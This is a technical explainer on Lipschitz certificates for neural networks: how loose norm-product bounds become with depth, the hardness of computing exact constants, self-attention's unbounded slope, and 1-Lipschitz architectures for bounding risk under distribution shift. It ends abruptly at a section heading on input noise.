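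Another test varied the radius around a chosen input to a network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each. The norm-product bound was 3.07 × 10^10, while the gradient at that input had a norm of 0.0015, which is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the local certificates fell by many orders of magnitude, and the most accurate version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. At the smallest radii, the certificates came close to the lower bound, so they were almost exact.

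Bound propagation takes less computation to bound a network's behavior over a region of inputs. It computes lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. A ReLU with input s outputs s if s is always positive in the region and 0 if s is always negative. If s can lie between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0, at least s, and never above the straight line ¾(s + 1). According to Gokavarapu and colleagues, the method takes a fixed number of passes through the network, each requiring computation proportional to the number of weights.

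These limits apply to the network's outputs. To bound its slope, one can compute the matrix product for the gradient, using a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron that cannot switch and the interval from 0 to 1 for each neuron that can. On the region from −1 to 1, both neurons of |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can switch. The gradient is the difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the certificate of 1 is exact. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the gradient is the sum of the two numbers, so the certificate is 2, twice the true slope. This bound is too large because the calculation treats the slopes as independent, although one neuron is active exactly when the other is not. Splitting the region at 0 fixes both slopes on each side and lowers the certificate to 1. In a larger network, s neurons that can switch may require up to 2^s such pieces.

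### A small output range does not mean a small slope

Gokavarapu and colleagues propose a shortcut for deriving a Lipschitz constant from bound propagation. Their Lemma 4.4 states that if an output varies by at most R over a region that contains a ball of radius r, its local Lipschitz constant is at most R/r.

The bump h from above is a counterexample to the lemma. Between −1 and 1, a ball of radius 1, its output stays between 0 and 0.01, so the lemma gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.01, but the true constant is 10. In the proof, Gokavarapu and colleagues note that two points in the ball are at most 2r apart. But bounding a ratio from above requires a lower limit on the distance in the denominator, and two points can be arbitrarily close. The proof offers replacing r with 2r as an adjustment, but this makes the stated constant even smaller.

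The error would carry over into a shift-risk bound. If all the source data sit at 0 and a shift moves them to 0.001, the average output rises by 0.01, but the bound computed with the lemma's constant is only 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The paper's shift-risk inequality does not depend on the lemma, but it needs a sound constant, which bounds on a network's outputs do not supply.

If two points are at least r apart, the change in output divided by their distance is at most the output's range divided by r. Combining this limit with a slope bound for nearby points makes it possible to use local certificates.

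### Using a local certificate in the shift-risk bound

A local certificate can replace the global one without adjustment if its region contains all the source data and all the data the shift can produce. The set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is such a region, and it is convex, so a bound on the gradient there also bounds the Lipschitz constant. Small balls around each source image are not enough, because a limit on W1 still allows a few images to move far outside their balls.

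Suppose the composed loss lies between 0 and M, and its slope is at most L_loc within distance ε of every source point. Let (x, x′) be any pair in a coupling, where the source point x and the new point x′ share a label.

- If d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the straight line between the points stays inside the ball, and the loss rises by at most L_loc·d(x, x′).
- If d(x, x′) > ε, the loss rises by at most M, which is less than (M/ε)·d(x, x′).

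In both cases the rise is at most max(L_loc, M/ε) times the distance. Averaging over the coupling with the smallest average distance gives

R_Q ≤ R_P + max(L_loc, M/ε)·ρ.

If these numbers are all we know, the constant cannot be smaller. When M/ε is the larger term, an example is a loss that is 0 up to distance ε from the source data and M beyond it. The adversary can move a share of almost ρ/ε of the data just past distance ε, which brings the risk as close to the bound as we like.

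The term M/ε often dominates. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 30-layer network, the sharp drop came at a radius of 1/25. For a loss with a range of 1, the constant in the shift-risk bound would be at least 25 at that radius and at least 3,125 at the smallest radius, however close the local certificate comes to 0.0015. Both values are far below the norm product of 3.07 × 10^10, but the bound would also need a certificate around every source point, not just one. The constant is always at least M/ε, so the bound is vacuous whenever ρ is ε or more.

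The global constant can be the better choice. In the brightness example, M = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, so M/ε is 9, while the global constant is 2. Both are valid, so developers can use the smaller one.

For the certificate L_loc to enter on its own, something other than W1 has to limit the long moves. A cap on how far any image can move does this, provided that the cap is at most ε. Paired scans from two machines offer a softer version, because a hospital can count the pairs that are more than ε apart. If their share is q and the average distance between paired scans is ρ, the same two cases give

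R_Q ≤ R_P + L_loc·ρ + M·q.

If L_loc = 0.5, ε = 0.1, M = 1, the average distance is 0.02 and 1% of pairs are more than 0.1 apart, the risk can rise by at most 0.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.02. Without the fraction of pairs more than 0.1 apart, the constant is M/ε = 10 and the limit is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

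## Why are the certificates so large for deep models?

A certificate can be large because the network's true Lipschitz constant is large, or because the certificate is a loose upper bound on that constant. A better algorithm can tighten a loose bound, but reducing the true constant requires a different network or a different ground metric. Both causes probably contribute in most deep networks, but their shares are hard to determine because nobody can compute the true constant of a large network.

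### How looseness grows with depth

The two-ReLU network for |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a norm product of 2. Suppose we stack k copies of it, feeding each copy's output into the next. The stack still computes |x|, because taking the absolute value again changes nothing, so its Lipschitz constant is still 1. But each copy multiplies the norm product by 2, making it 2^k for the stack. That is 1,024 for 10 copies and about a billion for 30.

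From the second copy on, the input h is never negative. The first matrix turns h into the pair (h, −h), which is longer by a factor of √2. The ReLUs then replace −h with 0, which undoes this stretch. The second matrix adds the two numbers. Its norm is √2 because it stretches a pair by that much when the two numbers are equal, but here one of them is always 0. The norm product still includes both factors of √2.

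The same thing happens in larger networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) show in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the norm product is exact only if the ReLUs turn the direction of one matrix's longest output into the direction the next matrix stretches most. ReLUs can only keep or delete coordinates, so they can do little to align the two directions. If the directions are random and the layer is wide, the best choice of active neurons preserves only 1/π of the length. In the extreme case where each matrix stretches one direction much more than all others, the norm product is then too large by a factor of at least π per activation layer, or about 100 for five matrices. Trained weights are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

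LipSDP avoids the problem for |x|, since it certifies a constant of 1 for each copy and the product of these is 1. But for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, it gives 2 instead of 1, and for a stack of k copies it gives at least 2^k. This is because LipSDP ignores biases, so its certificate must also hold when each copy is replaced by ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), and the resulting stack has slope 2^k at 0.

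### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two layers (two weight matrices with one layer of ReLUs between them). An algorithm that could always decide in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) whether the constant is at most a given number would also solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think impossible. They proved this by taking a problem already known to be NP-hard, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, and building a network in which each corner of the cube corresponds to a choice of active neurons.

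*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that fast algorithms cannot, in general, even approximate the constant closely, at least when distance is the largest change in any one coordinate or the sum of the absolute changes. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that a standard logic problem called 3SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential time. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. The error factor that a fast algorithm can guarantee must therefore grow almost in proportion to the size of the network.

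*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a stronger result for three layers. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, including in the Euclidean metric, because it is already hard to tell whether the constant is zero. A two-layer network without biases outputs 0 at input 0. If its output is never positive, adding a ReLU on top gives a constant function, whose Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the resulting function has a positive Lipschitz constant. An approximation within any factor would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would determine whether the two-layer network ever has a positive output, which is NP-hard to decide. The paper also shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis, computing the constant exactly for two layers takes time that is a power of the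 network's size, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

These theorems describe the worst case, so the certificate for a particular trained network need not be loose. For very small networks, the exact constant can be computed. Jordan and Dimakis do this with a mixed-integer program that uses a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron to record whether it is active. For networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, this took about 69 seconds on average. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1 and measured distance by the largest change in any pixel. The norm product, with a factor to convert it from the Euclidean metric, was 3.1 times the true local constant, while the largest gradient among random inputs was 42 per cent too low. On small networks trained on synthetic data, the norm product was 11 times the true constant.

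CLEVER is a popular method that extrapolates from sampled gradients. Its estimate was 37 per cent too low on the digits and 28 per cent too high on the synthetic data, so it cannot be used as an upper or a lower bound.

### Measured gaps

For larger networks, we can only compare an upper bound with a lower one. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two inputs, so they could search a grid for the largest gradient. The largest gradient they found is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but they consider it a very good approximation in two dimensions.

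| Layers | Norm product | Largest gradient on the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From four to ten layers, the largest gradient found on the grid grew by a factor of 2.6, while the norm product grew by a factor of 583. Unless the grid missed a much steeper region, nearly all the growth in the certificate came from the bound becoming looser.

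For AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, the norm product was 3.62 × 10^7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the loss is at most 1 and changes no faster than the network's output, the shift-risk bound is vacuous at a radius of 2.8 × 10^(−8). Changing one pixel by one grey level out of 255 in one of every 140,000 images moves the images that far on average. Scaman and Virmaux leave open how much the norm product overestimates the network's true Lipschitz constant.

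In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the norm product with the largest gradient norm at the training images. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the two differed by a factor of about 10^40. The norm product was about 10^27 before training began.

They argue that the lower bound is much closer to the truth, at least near the data. In a test with two inputs, the largest gradient at the training points was 135.8, and a dense search of the whole region raised it only to 144.2, while the norm product was 389.1. For the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients and computed the gradient at a million mixtures of them. The gradients rose by less than a factor of two. This evidence is persuasive for inputs that resemble photographs, but there could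 still be a narrow steep region elsewhere, so looseness could account for at most 40 orders of magnitude in ResNet50.

Width has a different effect from depth. When Khromov and Singh trained increasingly wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both bounds rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training images, then fell as width increased further.

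Training raises both bounds. In a fully connected network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 during training and the upper bound by a factor of 66. With 65,536 neurons per layer, the factors were 40 and 10. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound therefore stayed about the same in the narrower network and fell by a factor of four in the wider one. In these networks, training made the function steeper near the data but did not make the certificate looser relative to the lower bound.

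### Random networks

At the start of training, a network's weights are random, and here theory can separate the two causes. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of N neurons. The weights up to the last hidden layer are Gaussian with standard deviation √(2/N), close to a standard choice in practice. If the biases are zero and the network is wide enough, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, within a fixed factor of

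√(d · ln(eL)).

Going from one hidden layer to 50 multiplies this expression by only 2.2, but it multiplies the norm product by about 10^22. For large N, each of the 49 added layers has an N by N weight matrix with a spectral norm close to 2√2, or about 2.83.

On average, a random layer does not change the length of its input, because the matrix doubles the squared length and the ReLUs then remove about half of the result. The norm product instead multiplies the largest possible stretch of each matrix and leaves out the shrinking from the ReLUs, which is the same error as in the stack of absolute values.

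The theorem requires the width N to be at least of order d·L⁶·ln(eL). With d = 784 inputs and L = 50 hidden layers, this expression is about 6 × 10^13, far larger than the width of any real network. For networks with biases from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, Dirksen and colleagues prove the same lower bound and an upper bound of order √d·(√L + √(ln N)). An earlier upper bound by the same group grew exponentially with depth. Neither result covers trained networks.

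### Networks that really are steep

Even a perfect certificate could be too large to be useful, because a classifier that gives confident, correct answers to two similar images of different classes has to change its output quickly between them. In the lesion example, erasing the lesion moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2. If the predicted probability of a tumour drops from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1, it falls by at least 0.8, so its slope is at least 0.4 somewhere between the two images. If the loss is one minus the probability of the true class, the composed loss also has a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.4.

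Brightening every pixel by 0.01 moves each image by 2.24. The increase in risk allowed by the shift-risk bound is then at least 0.4 × 2.24, or about 0.9, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. Better certification cannot reduce this figure. The predictor may completely ignore a uniform change in brightness, but the bound uses a single Lipschitz constant for all directions, including the one that erases lesions.

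Mislabelled training images also require steepness, because to fit one, a network has to give it a different answer from similar images with correct labels. Khromov and Singh shuffled the labels of increasing shares of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their lower bound rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could fit them, then fell once there were too many to fit. Dirksen and colleagues also describe Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, a theorem showing that, for a broad class of models, fitting the training data exactly requires a large Euclidean Lipschitz constant unless the model has far more parameters than there are training points. This is consistent with the fall in both bounds for very wide networks.

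Continued training with cross-entropy makes the constant even larger. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 reduces the loss further without changing any answer. With two classes and a margin of 2, the loss is log(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.127. Multiplying the logits by 5 reduces it to 0.00005 but also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 5. The loss never reaches zero, so larger logits always reduce it further. However, Khromov and Singh observed similar growth with squared error, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the constant rose during training, using exact values for small networks.

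Larger logits do less harm to the bound on the error rate. Multiplying them by 5 multiplies every margin, and the margin's Lipschitz constant, by 5, so making the ramp five times wider gives the same bound as before.

The Lipschitz constant is also a maximum over all inputs, most of which no scanner or camera would produce. Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, computed the ratio of output change to input change for pairs of MNIST test images. The largest ratio was 18.9, compared with a norm product of 2,042 and a tighter upper bound of 801. The 18.9 is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, though Bose calls it the actual constant. Pairs of real digits are also usually too far apart for this ratio to reveal a short stretch between them where the output changes rapidly.

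A local certificate could exclude unrealistic inputs, but this would require describing the set of realistic images precisely enough for a proof. The set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is easy to describe, but almost all of those images are noise.

### Self-attention has no finite global constant

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, turns its input into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image). Its self-attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence, and the weights depend on the vectors themselves. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the standard form, dot-product attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. This is a property of the layer itself, so no certification method can produce a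 finite constant for it on such inputs.

The output of self-attention can change arbitrarily fast with its input, even when each token is a single number. Let token i attend to token j with a weight proportional to e^(x_i·x_j), and let its output be the weighted average of all the x_j. Suppose there are three tokens, at 0, R and −R. For the token at 0, every product is 0, so all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. If this token moves slightly to t, its products with the other two become tR and −tR. The weights shift towards R in proportion to R, and they multiply values of size R. The output therefore rises at a rate of 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The first term is the variance of the three tokens, which grows without limit as R increases.

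Limiting the inputs restores a finite constant, and so does changing the formula for the attention weights. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) recounts that Kim and colleagues obtained a bound that holds on the whole space by making the weights depend on the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product. If the weights in the example are proportional to e^(−(x_i − x_j)²), the slope at 0 stays below 1.65 for every R. When R is large, the other two tokens are so far away that their weights almost vanish. Developers who want a small certificate can build such a layer into the network before training, but this does not help certify an existing transformer that uses dot products.

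Transformers have bounded inputs in practice, but the Lipschitz constant can still be large. Pixel values have a limited range, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite. Luo and colleagues' review of Lipschitz continuity collects several bounds for one attention layer with a single set of attention weights. A 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues grows with the square of the number of tokens n. Another 2024 bound, by Castin and colleagues, grows only with the square root of n, and with the square of the radius of the input region. If the norms of the layer's matrices are all 1, this second bound is about 122 for 1,000 tokens in a ball of radius 1, and about 11,000 in a ball of radius 10. Twelve layers with a bound of 122 each would give a product of about 10^25.

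A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues takes account of how the attention is spread. Let P be the matrix of attention weights, A the matrix that produces the dot products, and W_V the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging. As Luo and colleagues state it, the bound is

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖x‖²·‖A‖·s),

where s is the largest norm, over the tokens, of the softmax function's derivative. When a token divides its attention equally between two others, this norm is 0.5, and when it gives one of them 99 per cent, the norm is only 0.02. Since P and s depend on the input x, the formula bounds the slope at one input, and a certificate needs its largest value over the whole region. For 1,000 tokens in the ball of radius 1, ‖P‖ is at most √1000 and s is at most 0.5, which gives about 33 instead of 122. This is a clear improvement for one layer, but the product of twelve such bounds is still above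 10^18.

Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, because dot-product attention on unbounded inputs has no norm product.

### Distances between texts

Images have at least an obvious family of metrics, but text consists of discrete tokens, so no word can change by a small amount. A language model's sensitivity is therefore undefined until someone chooses a ground metric.

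One way to measure the distance between two texts is to count the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Two different texts are then at least 1 apart, so any loss between 0 and M has a Lipschitz constant of at most M, whatever the network. This certificate requires no computation, and it is useful when a shift affects few texts. If 3 per cent of the texts have one word replaced, the risk can rise by at most 0.03·M. But if new users phrase everything differently, the average distance is several words, and the bound is vacuous because it exceeds M.

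A better network would hardly help, because changing a single word can reverse the correct answer. "The scan shows a tumour" and "The scan shows no tumour" are one edit apart. With the loss from the lesion example, for which M = 1, a classifier that gives the right answer to each with a probability of at least 0.9 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.8. "A tumour is visible on the scan" means the same as the first sentence but is several edits away from it.

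Another choice of metric is the Euclidean distance between the vectors that the model assigns to tokens, which makes the metric part of the model. If developers multiply all these vectors by 10 and divide the weights applied to them by 10, the model gives the same answers, but its Lipschitz constant is ten times smaller and every distance is ten times larger. The shift-risk bound does not change, but comparing the constants of two language models is meaningless unless both use the same metric. Points between the vectors don't correspond to any text, so a certificate for the whole region covers many inputs that no user can type.

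The Euclidean distance also requires texts of equal length. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) avoids this by using the Wasserstein distance, which can compare sentences of different lengths if each one is treated as a distribution over its token vectors. But if those vectors do not encode word order, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are at distance 0, and a model that gives them different answers has no finite Lipschitz constant in that metric.

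## Can a network be trained to have a small certificate?

An ordinary network has a very large norm-product bound because nothing keeps the norms of its layers small. Developers can limit these norms during training. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and every activation function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the norm product is at most 1 at any depth. The network is then 1-Lipschitz by design, and its certificate takes no further computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks.

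Limiting the norm product does not by itself make it a tighter bound on the true Lipschitz constant. If the product overestimates the true constant by a factor of 1,000, a network with a certificate of 1 has a true constant of 0.001 and may be too flat to separate the classes well. Much of the design work therefore goes into layers for which the norm product is nearly exact.

### Why ReLU layers with norm 1 are too flat

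Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the two-ReLU network for |x|, both matrices have norm √2, so the normalised network computes |x|/2. Its certificate is 1, but its true Lipschitz constant is ½. A stack of k normalised copies computes |x|/2^k, still with a certificate of 1, and after ten copies the slope is below 0.001. The gradient that reaches the first layer shrinks by the same factor, which also hurts training.

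Better weights or extra layers cannot fully repair this. Suppose the first layer multiplies a single input x by several weights. When x is very large, only neurons with positive weights respond, and when x is very negative, only those with negative weights do. Let p and q be the Euclidean lengths of the vectors of positive and negative weights. A norm of at most 1 requires p² + q² ≤ 1. Later layers cannot increase the slope, so the output's slope is at most p on the far right and at most q on the far left. Either p or q is at most 1/√2, so no such network can compute a multiple of |x| steeper than 0.71·|x|. Brau and colleagues credit Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) with the general point that ReLU stacks with constrained norms cannot represent |x| without losing gradient.

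Spectral normalisation can also flatten a network that has no ReLUs, because it divides all of a matrix's stretch factors by the largest one. For example, if there are two coordinates, and one matrix stretches only the first by 10 while the next stretches only the second by 10, the two normalised matrices together shrink every vector by a factor of 10.

### Orthogonal layers and sorting

A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its stretch factors are 1. Developers can encourage orthogonality with a penalty in the training loss, but this only brings the matrix close to orthogonal. It is safer to build the matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. In two dimensions, for instance, the parameter can be an angle, and the formula gives the matrix that rotates vectors by that angle.

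Another method, Björck orthogonalisation, repeatedly replaces W by W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step turns a stretch factor σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A factor that starts between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1, so stopping early is safe. If power iteration stops early and underestimates the norm of W, dividing by that estimate leaves a norm above 1. Software errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded.

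The activation function must preserve lengths as well. GroupSort does this by dividing the neurons into groups and sorting the numbers in each group. Sorting only reorders numbers, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. To compute |x|, the first matrix turns x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the row (1, −1)/√2 turns this into |x|. Both matrices have norm 1, so the certificate is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|. The certificate stays exact when we stack copies of this network.

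The same holds for larger networks. If the matrices are square and orthogonal, the activations sort their inputs, and the last layer is a single row of length 1, the gradient has length 1 at almost every input. The norm product then equals the true constant at any depth.

ReLUs can work too if the layer also adds its input to its output. For example, x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two terms gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but the slope is 1 where the ReLU is inactive and −1 where it is active, so the true constant is 1. Brau and colleagues list several layers of this kind. They also cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz networks with such connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

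### Any decision boundary remains possible

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not limit what it can learn. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing its logits by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest.

Béthune and colleagues also give a direct construction, which scores each input by its distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has Lipschitz constant 1 and the right sign everywhere, however jagged the boundary is. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore separate two classes without error if they are some positive distance apart. As a test, the team trained such a network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires a very complicated boundary.

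The argument does not extend to regression, where the size of the output matters. It also does not guarantee a useful certificate. In the lesion example, two images with opposite diagnoses are 2 apart, so if a 1-Lipschitz score is +1 for one image, it cannot be below −1 for the other. When images from different classes are closer together, their scores can differ by even less.

### Reading L against the margin

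Dividing the logits by a large constant can make L arbitrarily small, but it cannot make a classifier more robust because it changes no prediction. The bound on the error rate shows why, since it adds the transport term L_m·ρ/γ to the average ramp loss on P.

In the earlier example, with L_m = 2, ρ = 0.01 and a ramp width γ of 0.32, the average ramp loss was about 9.4 per cent and the transport term about 6.3 per cent. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces L_m to 0.2 and every margin to a tenth. If γ is also reduced to 0.032, each image has the same ramp loss as before and the transport term is 0.2 × 0.01/0.032, again about 6.3 per cent, so the bound is unchanged. If the developers kept γ at 0.32, the transport term would fall to 0.6 per cent, but nearly all the margins would lie below γ and the bound would get worse.

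For cross-entropy, dividing the logits changes the bound because it changes the loss. As the divisor grows, L approaches 0, but the source risk approaches that of a predictor that gives every class equal probability (2.3 with ten classes).

The certified radius is the distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. Brau and colleagues give it as the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits. They compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, which drops to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

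Two certificates are hard to compare without the margins. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes two small networks that each classified about 45 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with a certificate of 15.2 and the other with a certificate of 7,618.8. The network with the smaller certificate kept more of its accuracy under strong attacks, so the Lipschitz constraint helped, but the factor of 500 between the certificates does not measure by how much.

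### How the loss sets the trade-off

Many 1-Lipschitz functions may fit the same data, and the loss determines which one training favours. Suppose that inputs lie on a line and the two classes are equally common. The healthy cases lie at 1 (90 per cent) and 11 (10 per cent), and the tumour cases lie at 10 (90 per cent) and 0 (10 per cent). A 1-Lipschitz score can classify every case correctly, but then no margin can exceed 1, because each large group is at distance 1 from a small group of the other class.

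The developers choose the factor τ in the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−τm)), where m is the margin. At τ = 1, the best 1-Lipschitz score gives the two large groups a margin of 2.3 but gets both small groups wrong, for an error rate of 10 per cent. At τ = 10, the best score gets every case right, with margins of 0.6 for the large groups and 0.4 for the small ones. The change comes at τ = 2.8. Raising τ concentrates the loss on mistakes, so widening the margin on cases that are already correct reduces the loss less.

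Raising τ loosens the shift-risk bound. Multiplying the score by τ inside the loss has the same effect as allowing the network a Lipschitz constant of τ, so the certificate of the composed loss rises from 1 to τ. As τ approaches 0, training maximises only the average margin. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the best score is then the function whose averages over the two classes differ by the transport distance between the classes. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half, even when the classes do not overlap.

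They conclude that 1-Lipschitz networks have a poor reputation partly because τ is usually set to 1. With a tuned loss, their small convolutional network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. This supports their claim about the loss, but unconstrained networks have exceeded 95 per cent for years.

### Accuracy in practice

The usual score for these networks is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius exceeds a stated distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following results for CIFAR-10. BRONet dates from 2025 and AOL from 2022. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

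| Network | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet layers, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

AOL has the lowest accuracy of all the networks but the highest certified accuracy at 0.42 of those trained without generated images. The largest gains come from adding training images produced by a generative model. The network in the last row also has twice as many parameters as the other LipNeXt entry, so the images do not account for the whole improvement.

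On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 57.0 per cent accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. When Hu and colleagues trained for a certified radius of 1 instead, accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent, and certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4 per cent. The 16-point drop in accuracy is consistent with the trade-off that Béthune and colleagues describe. Even the more accurate model is well behind unconstrained networks, which have long exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

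The theory proves that good 1-Lipschitz classifiers exist but not that training finds them, so it does not explain this remaining gap. Hu and colleagues note that earlier models often underfit even CIFAR-100, but their own models kept improving with width. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width raised accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. They trained with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the computation.

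Sources disagree about how much computation orthogonal layers add to training. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the overhead as limited, while Hu and colleagues call it substantial and designed LipNeXt to avoid most of it. They update the orthogonal matrices by small rotations instead of rebuilding them from free parameters.

Certified accuracy gives a bound on the error rate under shift. If labels stay with their images, a new image is misclassified only if its source image lacked a certificate at radius ε or moved by more than ε. The error rate on Q is at most the uncertified share plus ρ/ε. For the best CIFAR-10 model, with ε = 0.14 and ρ = 0.01, this gives 18.3 + 7.1 = 25.4 per cent, apart from sampling error. But brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves the image by 0.55, and the bound is vacuous for a shift that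 large.

### Transformers

Standard transformers are harder to constrain because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the architecture as well as the training. A normal transformer layer adds a block's output to its input, so the layer's constant can be 2 even if the block's constant is 1, and twelve layers can reach 2^12 = 4,096. They replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1. They also removed layer normalisation, limited the size of the token vectors at the input, and divided the dot products in attention by the vectors' dimension instead of its square root. These changes let them bound the size of the token vectors at every layer and, from that, the slope of attention.

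During training, they reduced any stretch factors that had grown too large. One of their methods, the spectral soft cap, applies the polynomials x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all of a matrix's stretch factors at once. With α = 0.1, a factor of 0.1 hardly changes, while a factor of 1 falls to 0.973. They combined this with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum norm, and proved that a suitable α keeps every matrix's stretch factors below a chosen cap. For some models they used spectral normalisation instead.

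A transformer with about two million parameters and a certificate below 2 correctly predicted 60 per cent of next tokens in Shakespeare's text. The results were much worse for a model with 145 million parameters on internet text.

| Cap on layer norms | Certified constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary baseline) | None | 39.4% |

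The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text. Once the cap exceeds 1, the weighted average no longer stops the constant from growing with depth. (For feedforward blocks, the printed formula divides by the activation function's maximum slope, 1.1289, although the rescaled activation already accounts for it. Correcting this would raise the certificate of 10 by at most about 13 per cent.)

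Dividing the last constrained model's logits by 10^264 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions, but its margins would shrink by the same factor. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the certificate is very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Since their bound on attention grows with the size of the token vectors, these small activations suggest that it overestimates the slope on ordinary text, but they don't establish how steep the model is on other inputs. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter certification methods to future work.

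## Which certificates avoid the network's Lipschitz constant?

Developers can bound a network's risk under shift without retraining it or using its Lipschitz constant. They can add random noise to each input, which limits how fast the average loss changes, whatever the network. They can also keep the network unchanged and search for the most harmful change to each test image, or measure the shift by how much the two distributions overlap instead of how far apart they are.

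### Adding noise to the input

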